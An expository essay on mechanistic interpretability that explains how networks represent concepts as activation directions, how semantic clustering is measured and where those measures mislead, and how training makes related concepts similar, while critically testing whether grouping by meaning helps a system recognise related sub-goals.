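# How neural networks organise concepts by meaning and use them in pursuing goals

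## How a network represents a concept, and why grouping by meaning might matter for goals

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the results, usually after suppressing values below a threshold. The weights start out random, and a training procedure gradually adjusts them over a very large number of examples to produce better outputs. The people who build a network therefore know how it was trained, but this doesn't tell them in any detail what it learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the numbers inside the network.

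Trained networks tend to give related concepts similar internal representations. The numbers that represent "dog" are more like those for "wolf" than those for "truck". If a network groups things by meaning, it may also group its own aims by meaning and recognise that two quite different actions would lead to the same result, but this inference rests on several assumptions, each of which could be wrong.

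### Activations and the residual stream

A network's activation at a layer is the list of numbers it computes there for one input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for every position in the text. A list of a thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers describe activations as vectors, with lengths, directions and angles between them.

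Most current language models are transformers, and much of the research on them focuses on the residual stream, a vector at each text position that every layer reads and adds to. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the stream at any depth is that embedding plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and the multi-layer perceptrons between them transform what each position already holds. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

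*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this process with the word "bank". The word's vector starts the same in a text about loans as in a text about rivers. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier, attention layers add information from those positions, and the vector comes to represent a riverbank.

### Concepts, features and directions

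*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisably the same from one context to another. "A dog" and "the colour red" are concepts, and a network may also have concepts that people have no word for. A concept representation is the pattern of activity by which the network registers that the concept is relevant.

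Such a pattern is often hard to find in a single neuron, meaning one number in the list, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This may be because networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap (superposition). Researchers have mostly turned to directions instead. A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which activity grows as the concept becomes more present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present.

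Suppose one direction stands for furriness and another for pointed ears. Different cats score high on both, so their activations are close together and form a cat region. Beckmann and Queloz caution that a high score doesn't always mean a large amount of something. It may for loudness, but for a particular bridge it means something more like how strongly the input involves that bridge.

One practical reason to expect a network to represent features as directions is that a neuron can pick out such a feature in a single step, because it starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. A feature represented in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give this as part of their case for the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hypothesis has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation rather than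 a law.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can refer to directions, entries in a learned dictionary or nodes in a circuit, while Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve it for units that do not break down into simpler independent ones. Barez and colleagues add the condition that a feature must be causally relevant to the concept's expression. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes a definition of representation from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben that includes a similar condition, that changing the relevant part of the model must change the role the concept plays in the prediction. A looser usage is safer here, in which a feature is any unit of representation that an analysis finds, whether a neuron, a direction or a dictionary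 entry, because the causal conditions make it true by definition that the network uses what it represents, which is one of the things in dispute.

### Computing a direction

The commonest recipe needs only two sets of texts, one in which the concept is present and one in which it is absent:

direction = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

In a toy layer whose activations are three numbers, suppose texts about dogs give an average activation of (3, 2, 1) and comparable texts without dogs give (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves (2, 0, 0), the direction for dogs.

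The cancelling works only if everything other than the concept has a similar average in both sets, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states explicitly. Suppose the dog texts are also longer, and length raises the third number, so that their average is (3, 2, 2). The recipe then returns (2, 0, 1), which mixes dog with length, and the result alone doesn't reveal the mixture. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists the usual sources of this problem as length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. When no matched texts exist, researchers often subtract the average over the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This is convenient but loses some of the control that matching provides.

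### Measuring closeness

Researchers usually measure how similar two representations are with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose the activation for dog is (4, 1, 0), for wolf (4, 0, 1) and for truck (0, 1, 4). The first number might track being a canine, the second belonging to people and the third size, although the entries of a real activation are seldom so easy to interpret. Each vector has length √17. Multiplying the dog and wolf vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives 16, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 17, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.94. The same calculation for dog and truck gives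 1/17, or about 0.06.

Cosine similarity can be misleading when computed on raw activations. If all words shared a large component that added 10 to every entry, dog and truck would become (14, 11, 10) and (10, 11, 14). Their cosine similarity would rise to 0.96, even though the difference between the two vectors would be unchanged. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting a baseline, the mean activation over 100 assorted words, before making any comparisons. Without some such correction, a high cosine similarity is very little evidence that two concepts are related.

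### Four tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to interpretability research. Some researchers divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does, while others start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

One way to take a network's activations apart is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts on which each feature is most active and try to name the feature.

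A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a chosen concept in a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights also define a direction, which can differ from the one given by the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that a standard probe can tilt away from a concept's true direction because this reduces interference from another feature.

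Steering means adding a multiple of a concept direction to a model's activations during a run and observing the output. If the direction labelled "dog" does represent dogs, adding it while the model writes about a pet of unspecified species should make the model more likely to describe a dog.

Ablation, by contrast, means removing a component or direction and checking which behaviour disappears. Removing the first axis from the toy vectors leaves dog as (0, 1, 0) and wolf as (0, 0, 1). These are perpendicular, so all of the similarity between dog and wolf came from that axis.

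### What similar representations could do

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) argues that similarity between patterns should affect what a network learns. In its example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, which changes the connections through which the chimpanzee pattern has its effects. If gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, the change also alters the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network predicts that gorillas like onions even though it was never trained on that fact.

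Suppose a later unit scores each toy vector by multiplying its entries by weights and adding the results. Training then raises the score for dog by adding a hundredth of the dog vector to those weights. The score rises by 0.17 for dog, 0.16 for wolf and 0.01 for truck. Training on dog also raises the other scores, in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with dog's.

This spreading is sometimes unwanted, but further training can undo it. If gibbons and orangutans turn out to dislike onions, training removes the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, while keeping the link to the part specific to chimpanzees. What spreads also depends on which patterns are similar in the first place. According to *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, the experimenters in many early demonstrations had chosen suitably similar patterns themselves.

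### Goals and sub-goals

A goal, in the behavioural sense, is an outcome that a system tends to bring about from many starting points, changing its actions when the old ones would no longer work. A system does not need wishes or awareness to have a goal in this sense, and a thermostat just about counts as having one. A sub-goal is a state that the system pursues because reaching it helps achieve a further goal.

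Suppose an agent has to get into a locked room, and the key is in a drawer at the other end of the corridor. The agent walks away from the door, takes the key, comes back and goes in. Holding the key looks like a sub-goal, but by definition it is one only if the agent pursues it because it helps the agent get into the room. To check this, we can change the situation. If the door is open, the agent should ignore the drawer, and if the agent sees the lock being changed, it should stop fetching the old key. An agent that fetches the key anyway is acting out of habit or has come to pursue keys for their own sake. When the door is locked and the key fits, nobody could tell by watching whether an agent is like this or is fetching the key to get into the room.

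The agent could also force the door with a crowbar or persuade a guard to open it. A key, a crowbar and a guard have little else in common, but they are functionally related because they can all help bring about the same outcome. Semantic relatedness, by contrast, is closeness in meaning, through a shared category, shared properties or frequent association. For example, a key and a keyring are semantically close, even though a keyring can't open the door.

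### The argument in four premises

The thought that grouping by meaning could help a system with its goals is usually left vague. Reconstructed as an argument, it runs:

1. Related concepts have similar representations in the network.
2. Those representations drive behaviour.
3. The network represents its sub-goals in the same terms.
4. Closeness in meaning tracks usefulness for the same end.

Therefore, the system can recognise related sub-goals.

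For a system to "recognise" that sub-goals serve the same end, it is enough that learning about one changes how it treats the others, without separate training on each. Suppose an agent that has learned to fetch keys for locked doors meets its first keycard. If its representations of fetching a key and fetching a keycard overlap, the weights that produce walking and grasping in response to a locked door and a key will also act on the keycard. This is the same kind of generalisation as in the chimpanzee and gorilla example. The conclusion needs all four premises, and any one of them could be false while the other three are true.

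Premise 1 would be false if a network gave every concept a perpendicular direction or a unit of its own. Hinton and colleagues note that perpendicular patterns prevent all interference between memories but also rule out automatic generalisation. Each representation could still drive behaviour, sub-goals could still share the code, and keys and keycards would still be alike in meaning and use. But their representations would have a cosine similarity of 0, and what the network learned about keys would not carry over to keycards.

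Premise 2 is easy to accept too quickly. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues warn, and a neat grouping by meaning might be one of them. Later layers might also use the representations of dog and wolf but depend only on the second and third numbers, where the two differ, and not on the 4 that they share. Both representations would then affect behaviour, but the part they share would not, and the argument requires that part to have an effect.

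Premise 3 can fail because a network can have a concept of a key without having the key as a goal. It might represent keys whenever they appear in a text or an image, yet choose its actions using something that doesn't represent keys, such as a location on a map, a running estimate of how promising each move is, or many reflexes that link situations to movements. The network could group its concepts by meaning and appear to act purposefully without having any representation of "get the key" that a representation of "get the keycard" could resemble.

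Unlike the earlier premises, premise 4 concerns the world as well as the network, so inspecting the weights could not establish it alone. It has some plausibility, but also exceptions. Things with similar meanings often have similar properties, and things with similar properties often do the same job, as mugs and cups both hold tea. But "lock the door" is very close in meaning to "unlock the door" and cannot substitute for it, because it has the opposite effect. A crowbar is a good substitute for a key, even though the two are very different in meaning.

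A network could perhaps learn to place the key and the crowbar together because both open doors, and it might then recognise related sub-goals very well. But it would be grouping them by function, so the argument from meaning would not explain its success. "Related" has to mean the same thing in premise 1 as in premise 4, and much of the argument's appeal comes from letting the meaning change.

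## Kinds of relatedness in meaning and how clustering is measured

Coffee is related to tea because both are hot drinks, to a cup because people drink it from one, and to a nap because both can make a tired person more alert. A network could represent any one of these relations without the others. Researchers who report "semantic clustering" have usually found some mixture of shared category (coffee and tea) and association (coffee and cup). They have seldom tested whether things that serve the same goal, such as coffee and a nap, are also close together, although that relation matters most to an argument about goals.

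### Same category, association and same effect

*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) calls the relation between coffee and tea taxonomic similarity. Such things share a category or defining properties, and their names can often replace each other in a sentence. "She drinks coffee without sugar" still makes sense with "tea" in place of "coffee", but not with "cup". Coffee and cups have thematic relatedness because they appear in the same scenes and events.

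Some things, such as coffee and a nap, belong together only because they can serve the same purpose. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called such groupings ad hoc categories in 1983. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) gives the examples of things to take on a camping trip and things that could serve as firewood in an emergency. A chair and a fence post both belong to the firewood category but have little else in common.

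These kinds of relatedness overlap, which makes them hard to test separately. Coffee and tea both contain caffeine, so a network that places them close together might be grouping drinks or stimulants. Comparing coffee with decaf and with a nap is a better test. Decaf is almost the same as coffee in meaning but won't keep people awake, while a nap has little in common with coffee except that it also makes people more alert.

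Many standard tests don't separate category from association either. Researchers often compare a model's similarity scores with human ratings of word pairs. According to *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, the collections SimLex-999 and RG-65 isolate taxonomic similarity, but WordSim-353 and MEN measure a broader relatedness that mixes taxonomic similarity with association. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) uses a sharper test that compares a word with another member of its category, a thematic associate from a different category, and an unrelated word. The model passes only if the category member has the highest cosine similarity, so for coffee, tea would have to score higher than cup. The paper notes that models that learn meaning from which words occur together often fail to make this distinction.

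### What unrelated vectors look like

The simplest measure of relatedness inside a network is the cosine similarity between two activation vectors. Whether a cosine of 0.1 is negligible depends on how similar unrelated vectors would be.

Suppose we fix one direction in n dimensions and pick another at random. Turning the axes doesn't change any angles, so we can lay the first axis along the fixed direction. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and none of the coordinates is special, so each square averages 1/n. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the mean is 0 and

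standard deviation of the cosine = 1/√n

For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, as in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations above zero. A search for the closest pair needs a higher threshold, because a list of 5,000 words makes about 12.5 million pairs. Even if every word had a random direction, the closest pair would have a cosine of roughly 0.08.

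Real networks differ from this random baseline. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculated the cosine between the input embeddings of every pair of tokens in 13 models. The average was positive in every model and ranged from 0.02 to 0.53. In GPT-2 it was 0.27, while cosines between random directions in the same 768 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.036, so almost any two GPT-2 tokens would count as strongly related by the random baseline.

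Activations of unrelated tokens can have a high cosine similarity, mainly because all the activations share a large vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this vector in GPT-2 by averaging the activations of each token type and finding the centre of those averages. A typical token's distance from the centre was about 0.8 times the centre's own distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and only 0.3 times in the last. Suppose the parts of two activations that remain after subtracting the shared vector are perpendicular to each other and to that vector, and each is r times as long as it. The cosine between the activations is then 1/(1 + r²), so two unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.61 when r is 0.8 and about 0.92 when r is 0.3.

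*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its experimenters ran ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, through Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over each sentence instead lowered the figure to 0.453. But *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that averaging makes longer texts look more alike whatever they are about, because it shrinks the individual parts of the activations and leaves the shared vector untouched.

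The usual remedy is to subtract the average activation first, which is called mean-centring. A few dimensions with oversized values, which *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) calls rogue dimensions, can still dominate the result, so some researchers go further. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) subtracted the mean from the embeddings of papers on transportation, removed the direction of greatest variation and rescaled every dimension. The median cosine between two papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010.

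After centring, however, a cosine of 0 means that two items are about as similar as average for the chosen list, so the result depends on the list. Centring on a list of drinks would remove much of what coffee and tea share, while centring on all nouns would keep it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found a related difficulty when comparing a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring helped to separate the three broad types of group tested but slightly blurred the differences within them. The overall correlation rose from 0.185 to 0.301, but the correlation within each type fell.

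### Clusters and human categories

A cosine compares only two items at a time, so researchers usually look for groups across a whole vocabulary with k-means clustering. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, K, and the program picks K starting centres. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

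Suppose the activation for each of four words is a single number: robin 1, sparrow 2, chair 8 and table 9. With K = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2, k-means assigns robin to the first centre and the other three words to the second, which moves to their mean, 6.33. Sparrow is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres settle at 1.5 and 8.5, with the birds in one cluster and the furniture in the other. This match with the categories is informative because k-means never used them. K-means returns K clusters even when the data has no natural groups, so getting clusters is not informative by itself.

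Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, applied this method to more than 40 language models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology experiments, in which people judged, for instance, how typical a chair is of furniture. They clustered both the models' input embeddings and their activations for each item's word when it was placed in the sentence "This is a [word]." They set K to the number of human categories and compared the clusters with those categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much information an item's cluster gives about its category, corrected for chance. AMI is 1 when the clusters match the categories perfectly and about 0 when they are random.

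Every model scored above chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, rivalled the best layers of modern models.

The result supports premise 1 across a fairly wide range of taxonomic categories. But the test included no thematic associates, so it couldn't show whether coffee would be grouped with tea or with cup. Some of the categories are also partly defined by use. Pieces of clothing look alike in some ways, but they are clothing because people wear them. We therefore can't determine from the AMI of 0.55 how much of the grouping depends on shared properties and how much on shared function.

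Shani and colleagues also tested whether cosine similarity reflects how typical a member is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, so "robin" should have a higher cosine similarity to "bird" than "penguin" does. They ranked each category's members by cosine similarity and compared the ranking with human typicality ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. BERT reached 0.38 with its input embeddings, but most decoder models, which generate text, stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

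A low correlation here shows that closeness to the category's name is a poor guide to typicality. The model could still have information about typicality along a direction that contributes little to the overall cosine. But the result is a reason not to read fine distinctions into cosine similarities, since "penguin" can be firmly in the bird cluster even if its exact position there means very little.

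Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated this test with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which might be less messy than raw activations. They worked mainly on a small Gemma model and counted two words as similar if they activated many of the same features. The clusters matched human categories no better than those from ordinary activations, and the correlations with typicality were close to zero. They also added compatible adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should stay active, but some of them disappeared. The change in a concept's set of features seems to be rather different from how people think the concept has changed.

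Shani and colleagues conclude from a third comparison that models compress information efficiently while people preserve richer meaning. They scored each grouping by adding the number of bits needed to describe it to the average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre, with lower scores being better. The models' clusters scored lower than human categories throughout. This result is less striking because the models' clusters were made with k-means, which chooses clusters to minimise that squared distance, an advantage the human categories didn't have.

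### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without sorting items into groups. It calculates the similarity of every pair of items in each system, then correlates the two lists of similarities. The systems can be two networks, a network and a brain, or a network and a set of human ratings. They don't need the same number of dimensions, because the method compares only the similarities between items.

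For instance, the cosines between the earlier toy vectors are 0.94 for dog and wolf, 0.06 for dog and truck, and 0.24 for wolf and truck. If people rate the same pairs 9, 1 and 2 out of ten, the correlation between the cosines and the ratings is 0.997. A real study would need far more than three pairs, but the calculation would be the same.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, used the method to compare eight language models' activations with the models' behaviour for 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and chose the two most related to it. Each noun had 313 rounds, so that all the other nouns appeared with it once. In the other task, the model gave five free associations to a noun, and did this 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if the model tended to give the same responses to both.

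After mean-centring, the similarities between activations had an average correlation of 0.43 with those from the forced-choice task, but only 0.18 with those from free association. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that the second figure is lower because free association spreads answers over a huge vocabulary, leaving little overlap to measure. The difference therefore may not mean that activations reflect similarity more than association. The correlation with the average of the other seven models' similarities was much higher, at 0.74, so much of the structure is common to all eight models.

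The choice of text also mattered. The forced-choice correlation was 0.35 when the researchers averaged each noun's activations over 50 natural sentences, and 0.46 when they used the task's own instructions. The best layer moved from about 30% of the way through the network to about 72%. A single figure for how well a model's geometry matches another measure therefore depends on several experimental decisions that the figure doesn't show.

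People don't agree perfectly with one another, so a model's correlation with human responses should be compared with a ceiling below 1. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions of experience. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87. When models had to name a concept's properties themselves, the best correlation was about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. The same models can therefore look nearly human or far from it, depending on whether the experimenter supplies the dimensions.

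Other comparisons find broad agreement that falls short of the agreement among people:

- *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues on 4.7 million judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. Two models and a group of people produced strongly similar maps of 1,854 objects, with interpretable dimensions such as being related to animals.
- In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), GPT-4 and several later models rated words more as people do than GPT-3.5 did, but by different amounts on different dimensions of meaning. Model size explained about 16% of the variation in agreement.
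- *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared completions of 846 analogies. Two random halves of the human answers had an average similarity of 0.898, while the closest model reached 0.825. Models and people agreed well on opposites and taxonomic relations and much less on some kinds of association.

All three measure models' outputs, which are only indirect evidence about the geometry inside the models. The internal evidence is weaker. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a correlation of 0.417 between the similarity of whole-response embeddings and people's judgements of whether the responses meant the same thing.

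Tests with whole sentences can also reveal a failure that lists of nouns can't. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) tested whether the similarity between sentences depends on who acts and who is acted upon. It found no robust sign of this across all the units in a layer. Among sentences with the same syntax, pairs with opposite roles were more similar than pairs with the same roles, whereas people's ratings depended more on the roles. A dog chasing a burglar and a burglar chasing a dog are related in meaning, but treating them as equivalent could lead to the wrong action.

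### Pictures of clusters

Papers on this subject often include a map in which animals form one cluster and vehicles another. Most of these maps are made with t-SNE or UMAP, which place points from a high-dimensional space on a page and are designed to keep near neighbours together. They can't preserve all the distances. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,097 points that are all equally far from one another, but a page has room for only three. A flat map of more than three unrelated activations therefore has to place some closer together than others.

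If the data has well-separated round clusters, t-SNE will show them. But it may also show clusters in data with almost none, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) demonstrates. In one of its examples, all the points are nearly the same distance apart, yet the plot shows two clear clusters. In another, a single badly placed point makes two real clusters appear as a shapeless blob. *DRtool* (2025) adds that the sizes and positions of clusters can be unreliable in both t-SNE and UMAP, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against reading the gaps between clusters as real distances.

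Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found the opposite error in a UMAP picture of features from the language model Gemma-2-2b. The picture separated two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space. Some neighbours are odd even in the original space. A search for "fox" led to features for Fox News whose nearest neighbour was "wolf", probably because the channel's name is spelled like the animal's.

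### Features that are active together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used t-SNE for illustration but worked in the full space to test their main claim, that features active in the same texts also have similar directions. They took about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both, only one, or neither was active.

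Raw counts would make common features look related to everything, so the researchers tried several corrections. The one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient:

φ = (both × neither − only A × only B) / √(A × not A × B × not B)

Each term is a number of blocks. Suppose features A and B are each active in 20 of 100 blocks. If they were independent, both would be active in about 4 blocks, and φ would be close to 0. If both are active in 16, neither is active in 76 and each is active alone in 4, so φ is (16 × 76 − 4 × 4)/1,600, or 0.75.

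Li and colleagues then grouped the features with spectral clustering, which needs only the strength of the connection between each pair. They did not use the features' directions at this stage. When they made two groups, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other mostly on ordinary English. When they made three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with every measure of co-occurrence they tried.

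To test whether the lobes also exist in the geometry, they clustered the same features by cosine similarity and calculated the AMI between the two groupings. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters, which keeps the clusters' sizes but destroys any match with the lobes. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, tested it on the held-out 20% of features, and compared it with the same classifier trained on random directions. The AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled baseline, and the classifier's result was 74 standard deviations above the one for random directions.

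Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But the number of standard deviations depends on the number of features as well as the strength of the relationship, and with thousands of features even a modest match will be far beyond chance. Individual neighbours are a better guide to strength. Features with higher cosine similarity had higher phi coefficients, and this tendency was clearer in layer 12 than at the start of the network.

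The lobes mostly reflect association. A feature for integral signs and one for the word "theorem" will often be active in the same block, though an integral sign isn't a kind of theorem. Li and colleagues call features that are active together "functionally" related, but they don't mean that the features produce the same outcome, as coffee and a nap both reduce tiredness. Features with similar directions need not be active together either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that a dictionary can include closely aligned features as long as the same input doesn't activate both.

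### Parallelograms hidden by word length

Li and colleagues also looked for relations between pairs of concepts. A famous claim about word vectors is that the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If the steps have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid. To find these shapes, the researchers took the differences between pairs of vectors and clustered them with k-means. If a network has a direction for "capital of", the step from Austria to Vienna and the step from Switzerland to Bern should fall in the same cluster.

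Their first search, among sparse autoencoder features, found mostly noise. They then tried the model's own early activations for pairs of words with known relations, but these also formed poor parallelograms. The differences between paired words varied most along a direction that tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, so its length distorted the parallelogram.

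They removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. Part of this improvement comes from the method itself, which uses labels for the relation each pair illustrates and can often separate even arbitrary groups in a space with many dimensions. A convincing test would find the directions using some pairs and look for parallelograms among others. The finding also concerns the model's activations, so it does not show that the shapes exist among autoencoder features, where the search began. It does show how a semantic relation can be present in a network but hardly visible in its raw distances.

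At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the whole cloud of features with a round one, which would spread about equally in every direction. The real cloud's spread fell steadily from its widest direction to its narrowest, most steeply in the middle layers. They also conclude that features cluster most strongly in those layers, but they report lower "clustering entropy" there, which by their own definition would mean weaker clustering, so that result is hard to use. They leave open why any of this structure forms.

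## Why training gives related concepts similar representations

Training usually rewards a network only for correct outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or the right next word. Related concepts end up close together as a side effect, largely because concepts that require similar outputs receive similar changes to their weights, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

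### Shared consequences

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the first mechanism exactly for a very simple network. The network takes an item such as a canary as input and outputs a list of the item's properties, with a single hidden layer in between. It only multiplies and adds, with no thresholds. In the simplest case each item has its own input unit, so the inputs for canary and salmon have nothing in common. Any similarity between their hidden activations has to come from training.

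Each property has its own set of weights, which the network uses to predict that property from the hidden layer. After each prediction about the canary, training changes the canary's hidden vector by

change = learning rate × sum over properties of (correct value − predicted value) × that property's weights

If the network's prediction of "moves" for a canary is too low, training shifts the canary's vector towards the weights for "moves". The salmon's vector shifts towards the same weights, because a salmon moves too. The two vectors become more alike, although training never compares a canary with a salmon.

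Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A slightly larger version of their example has one property common to all four items, one for each kingdom and one unique to each item:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
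| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard method called singular value decomposition breaks this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and the mode's singular value, s, measures how strongly the two patterns are associated.

We can find the modes by counting the properties that items share. Each item shares three with itself, two with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. We then give every item a score, and replace each item's score with the sum of all four scores, each multiplied by the number of properties that the two items share. Scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) all become 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. Scores of (1, 1, −1, −1), which separate the animals from the plants, are multiplied by 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Scores of (1, −1, 0, 0), which separate the canary from the salmon, are multiplied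 by 3 − 2 = 1, so they don't change. The same is true of (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates the oak from the rose. The singular values are the square roots of these multipliers: √7, √3, 1 and 1.

A network that starts with small random weights learns each mode separately. If a is the strength the mode has reached so far, then

rate of growth of a = 2a(s − a)

with time in units that depend on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the changes to each layer are proportional to the weights in the other, and both are close to zero. It speeds up as the weights grow, then stops when a reaches s and there is no error left to correct. The result is an S-shaped curve. If the mode starts with strength ε, learning it takes a time of about

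(1/s) × ln(s/ε)

The logarithm varies little between modes, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. With ε = 0.001, the network has half learned what all four items have in common by time 1.5, the difference between animals and plants by 2.2, and the differences between individual items by 3.5.

The hidden vectors separate in the same order. When the network has learned only the first mode, all four items have nearly the same vector. At time 2.7, the canary's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the salmon's and 0.25 with the oak's. By the end of training these have fallen to 0.37 and 0.14, because the network has also learned how the canary and the salmon differ. In this model, two members of a category have more similar vectors partway through training than at the end.

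This order of learning produces temporary mistakes. The network's prediction that a salmon flies rises to about 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, before falling back to 0. At the peak, the network has learned that flying goes with being an animal but has hardly begun to learn which animal flies. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with children's belief that worms have bones.

The same overlap lets the network generalise, as in the example of the chimpanzees and gorillas. If the network learns a new property of the canary by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, every other item gets a share of the property equal to its cosine similarity with the canary. This share shrinks as the concepts become more distinct. For the salmon, it would fall from 0.84 at time 2.7 to 0.37 after training.

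Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. For a category hidden in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues define

coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing about the category unless its coherence is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26. If they share only one feature, the coherence is 0.03. Red things, unlike dogs, have little in common except their colour. Things that keep people awake are more like red things in this respect, so a network may need many training examples that depend on that effect before it groups coffee with a nap.

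### Why the starting weights matter

Shared outputs encourage similar representations but don't guarantee them. A network with four hidden units could give each item its own unit and store the item's properties in that unit's outgoing weights. It would make the same predictions as a network with similar representations, but premise 1 would be false.

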